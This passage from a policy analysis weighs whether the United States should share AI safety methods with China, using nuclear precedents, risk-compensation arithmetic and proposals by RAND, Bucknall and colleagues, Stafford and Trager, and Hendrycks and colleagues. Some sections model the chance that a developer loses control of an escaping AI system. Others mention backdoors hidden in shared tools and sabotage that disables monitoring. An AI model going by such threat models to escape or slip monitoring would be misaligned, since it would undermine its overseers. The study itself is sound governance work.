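Help for Soviet-designed nuclear reactors was riskier. After fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, Western governments worried about similar plants elsewhere. The G7 agreed on an assistance programme in 1992, and the next year the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development opened the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund for urgent improvements.

The donors doubted that the oldest designs could reach Western standards at a reasonable cost and wanted them closed. But a government short of electricity might treat new safety equipment as a reason to keep an old reactor running, so the fund sought commitments to close the reactors in return for its grants.

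Those commitments had mixed results. Bulgaria was supposed to close four old reactors at Kozloduy in the late 1990s, provided it had other sources of power. It closed two at the end of 2002 and two at the end of 2006, just before it joined the European Union. Lithuania closed its two reactors at Ignalina in 2004 and 2009, also under its terms of membership. Russia had no prospect of membership. The first reactor at its Leningrad plant, which also received Western help, started up in 1973 with a design life of 30 years and ran until the end of 2018.

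These dates do not prove that aid kept the reactors open. Russia needed the electricity and paid for much of the modernisation itself. Without foreign help, it might have run the same reactors for just as long with worse equipment. Even if the aid did prolong their use, it could still have lowered the risk. Suppose a reactor has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year and would run for another 10 years, for a total risk of about 1%. If repairs halve the yearly risk, the total is lower than before if the reactor runs for less than about 20 years. The total would be 0.75% over 15 years and 1.2% over 25 years.

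The closures in Bulgaria and Lithuania suggest that a recipient is much more likely to keep a promise attached to a grant when it also wants something larger from the donor. The United States has no equivalent of EU membership to offer China. The closest is access to chips and markets, but some supporters of AI safety talks want to keep them separate from trade.

### Locks for Moscow but not Islamabad

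The United States shared the basic design of the permissive action link, a nuclear lock, with the Soviet Union but refused to give the technology to Pakistan. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher level of readiness, increasing the overall risk.

It was reasonable to fear that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons assembled. Observers widely believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which protected against theft and rogue officers but slowed any launch. A reliable lock would have given some of the same protection to an assembled weapon. The Soviet Union already kept many weapons ready to fire, so a lock could make them safer without changing as much about how its forces operated.

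Although Washington refused Pakistan one technology, it did help in other ways. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years on securing Pakistan's nuclear weapons, including on helicopters and night-vision goggles. Guarding stored weapons adds less to the appeal of using them quickly than fitting them with locks does.

RAND also blames a lack of earlier contact between experts for the failure to share the locks with Pakistan and China, even though other circumstances favoured doing so. American and Soviet specialists, by contrast, had been talking for some time. This is an argument for scientific meetings about AI now, even if neither government is ready to exchange anything valuable.

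The case is weaker as proof that sharing worked, because nobody knows how many unauthorised launches the locks prevented in the Soviet Union, or whether Soviet engineers would soon have built similar ones anyway. It does show that a state can judge the same technology safe to give to a rival but dangerous to give to a friendlier country, depending on how it expects each to behave afterwards.

### Seatbelts and brakes

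RAND thinks AI safety methods could have the effect American officials feared in Pakistan. It compares them to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure has made each one less dangerous.

A hospital, power company or army that will not use an unreliable AI system may accept one that is somewhat more reliable. In RAND's account, such adoption in China could harm the United States even if the system fails less often. China would become a stronger competitor, a system that was still unreliable could start a military crisis, and accidents in important systems could become large enough to affect other countries.

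Suppose each deployment of a system carries an independent 2% risk of a serious failure, and a shared method halves that risk.

| Risk per deployment | Number of deployments | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3 | 3.0% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 0.6% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 2.0% |

If deployments triple, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%, so the help has increased the risk. A method that halves the risk per deployment breaks even at about two deployments, and one that removes nine-tenths of it breaks even at about ten. A small improvement that makes people much more confident is therefore the most dangerous kind to share.

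The damage from each failure may also grow. If the method halves the risk of failure per deployment, but deployments rise by 50% and each failure does 50% more damage because the systems have more important jobs, expected harm rises by 12.5% (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125).

It is unknown how strongly AI developers would respond in this way. A company that accepts a fixed level of risk would offset every safety improvement by deploying more. A company that is short of chips or customers could not speed up much, however safe it felt. A developer that already releases systems as fast as it can would not release them faster because they became safer. Risk compensation should therefore be weakest in the least careful developers, who ought to be the main targets of a safety transfer but are also the least likely to use the help.

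Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne take the objection further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On those assumptions, safety work increases the expected harm, much as a climber who is sure to fall will be hurt less by falling early, from lower down.

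"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" considers three replies to its argument, which it calls optimism, mitigation and holism, and argues that all three face serious difficulties. Optimism denies that failure is inevitable, and mitigation relies on safety measures that limit the damage when failure comes. These two replies have force, because the argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is inevitable.

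Suppose a system without safety measures is certain to fail and do damage of 10, while a safer and more powerful one would do damage of 40 if it failed. The safety measures reduce the expected damage only if they cut the chance of failure below 25%.

Some methods also add to a rival's capabilities directly. RAND gives three examples:

- Training on human feedback, which improves capability as well as alignment, can teach a model American values or Communist Party ideology.
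- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can become a tool for training it to carry them out.
- Research into a model's inner workings has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese ones are.

RAND accepts that there is some truth in the reply that China's researchers will discover most of these things anyway, but answers that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. If Chinese developers would soon have a method without American help, the case for sharing it is also weaker, because sharing would add only a few months of extra safety.

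### Which kinds of help are least dangerous

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It could also expose secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software both sides use. They then compare four areas of work.

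| Area | Example | Why it might be safe to share | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | It confirms claims and need not improve the model | Inspectors may see secrets, or a hidden flaw may let one side cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | States may bend standards to their own advantage |
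| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | Both sides can see how the other uses it | The same tools can serve other purposes, or carry a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance also make it more useful |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the most suitable areas, though they don't rule out the other two. Evaluations are harder because a technique for testing models can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers to many questions. The instruction helped test what models could do, and some developers later built it into their products.

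The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for AI verification. It let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side learned little beyond what the treaty allowed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing AI verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses, to guard against hidden flaws.

Their comparison covers the dangers of cooperation but leaves the benefits for later work. That is a serious gap for anyone choosing what to share, because the areas where cooperation is safest may also help a careless developer the least. Such a developer will learn nothing from a protocol that records what everyone knows. Verification could help more, but indirectly. A government that can check that its rival is being careful has less reason to skimp on safety itself, and the trust problem in the two-player game becomes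 easier to solve.

RAND also prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and agreed danger thresholds. It adds that the United States could learn something in return, since all three of China's AI regulations in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting. Both governments would find an exchange easier to defend than one-way help.

Official help would also add to existing contact between American and Chinese researchers. By Bucknall and colleagues' count, China has been the most common foreign country for co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017. Published methods reach Chinese developers without any government programme, so official help would have to provide what papers leave out, such as working code, trained staff or experience of what went wrong.

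### Trading discoveries for restraint

A different proposal is for the leader to deliberately share some of its capabilities. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a long race between a leader and a laggard. Each gains from its own research along the way, but some discoveries turn out to harm everyone. The first to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss.

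In the model, the leader and the laggard can sometimes strike a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries it has already tested. The laggard keeps learning without repeating the leader's mistakes, and fewer people work on the most dangerous technology.

Paying the laggard in cash may not persuade it to stop racing. If the leader pays over time, it has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, so both have a reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

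Whether the leader and a laggard can strike a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out when the laggard is far enough behind. If those benefits and the final prize are both large, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to force one. Under some conditions, a bargain requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. The model does not give these thresholds in months for the United States and China, so estimates of a six- or eight-month lead are not enough to determine whether a bargain is possible.

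Stafford and Trager, like Aschenbrenner, take the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. Under it, countries get help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not developing nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could develop these weapons, and nine have. Alliances and other pressures also help explain why so few have done so, and critics think civilian help has sometimes given weapons programmes useful knowledge.

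For AI, the bargain conflicts with RAND's advice to avoid strengthening China. It also leaves out spending on safety, so it cannot show that a laggard would become more careful with the systems it still builds. Stafford and Trager do expect less racing to reduce the pressure to cut corners. The dividing line may also be hard to draw, because one general-purpose AI model can both tutor students and do AI research, whereas civilian reactors and bombs are at least different objects.

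### Sabotage instead of help

A state could also try to frighten a rival into stopping. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance because the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of its system or lost it. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

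One clear advantage of threats over gifts is that they can influence a developer that does not care about safety. A government that would ignore free advice might still slow a project down if it expected to lose the data centre otherwise.

But this threat targets dangerous ambition more than carelessness. If a rival would attack any project that came close to superintelligence, the developer gains little by being careful. It gains more by hiding the work, spreading it over many sites or finishing quickly, all of which make mistakes harder to catch. A threat would raise safety standards only if states attacked careless projects and left careful ones alone, which would require telling the two apart.

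Sabotage can also go wrong in ways that help usually does not. The victim may retaliate, or blame the wrong country. An attack that disabled a company's monitoring before it stopped the AI system would increase the danger it was supposed to prevent. Threats and help can be combined, as they are in the nuclear regime, but experts who suspect that their counterparts are looking for targets will not show them much. A government that wants both would do better to separate the people who offer help from those who plan attacks.

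### When a transfer lowers the total risk

The earlier formula for a developer's contribution to the total risk, b × e × u, also shows how much a safety transfer can backfire before it stops lowering the risk. If nobody could contain an escape (u = 1), the careless follower in that example contributed a risk of 2%, from a 10% chance of building a dangerous system (b) and a 20% chance of losing control of it (e). If help halved e to 10%, the follower's contribution would fall to 1%, but it would return to 2% if the help also doubled b to 20%.

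| What else the help does | b | e | Risk contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Makes the developer more capable | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Makes it much more capable | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Makes it more capable, and it runs two such systems instead of one | 15% | 19% | 2.9% |

Help that has one modest side effect can still be worthwhile, but two together can outweigh a large improvement in safety. The table also leaves out other developers, such as the leader, whose risk rises if the follower's progress makes it hurry and falls if the follower's new care reassures it.

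So a transfer is most likely to lower the total risk if the four premises set out earlier hold: the receiver lacks means more than will, it does not take more risk in response, the side effects on capabilities and secrecy are small, and the same effort would not do more good elsewhere. The cases and the arithmetic refine them in three ways:

- A payment that depends on results the donor can check may work even if the developer has little wish to be careful.
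- Help achieves little if the developer would soon have taken the same precaution without it.
- Some extra risk-taking is tolerable, as long as the risk of each deployment falls by a larger factor than the number of deployments and the damage from each failure rise by together.

Advice on monitoring AI agents and limiting what they can access comes closest to meeting these conditions. It reveals few secrets and does little to make a model more capable, though it could encourage a company to run more agents. Alignment methods that also improve performance are a harder case. Giving cash to a company that is already rich will probably achieve little unless the donor can check the results.

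A donor can start with help it could later withdraw. If the developer responds by taking more risk, the donor can recall visiting experts and stop payments, but it cannot take back a method the developer has learned.
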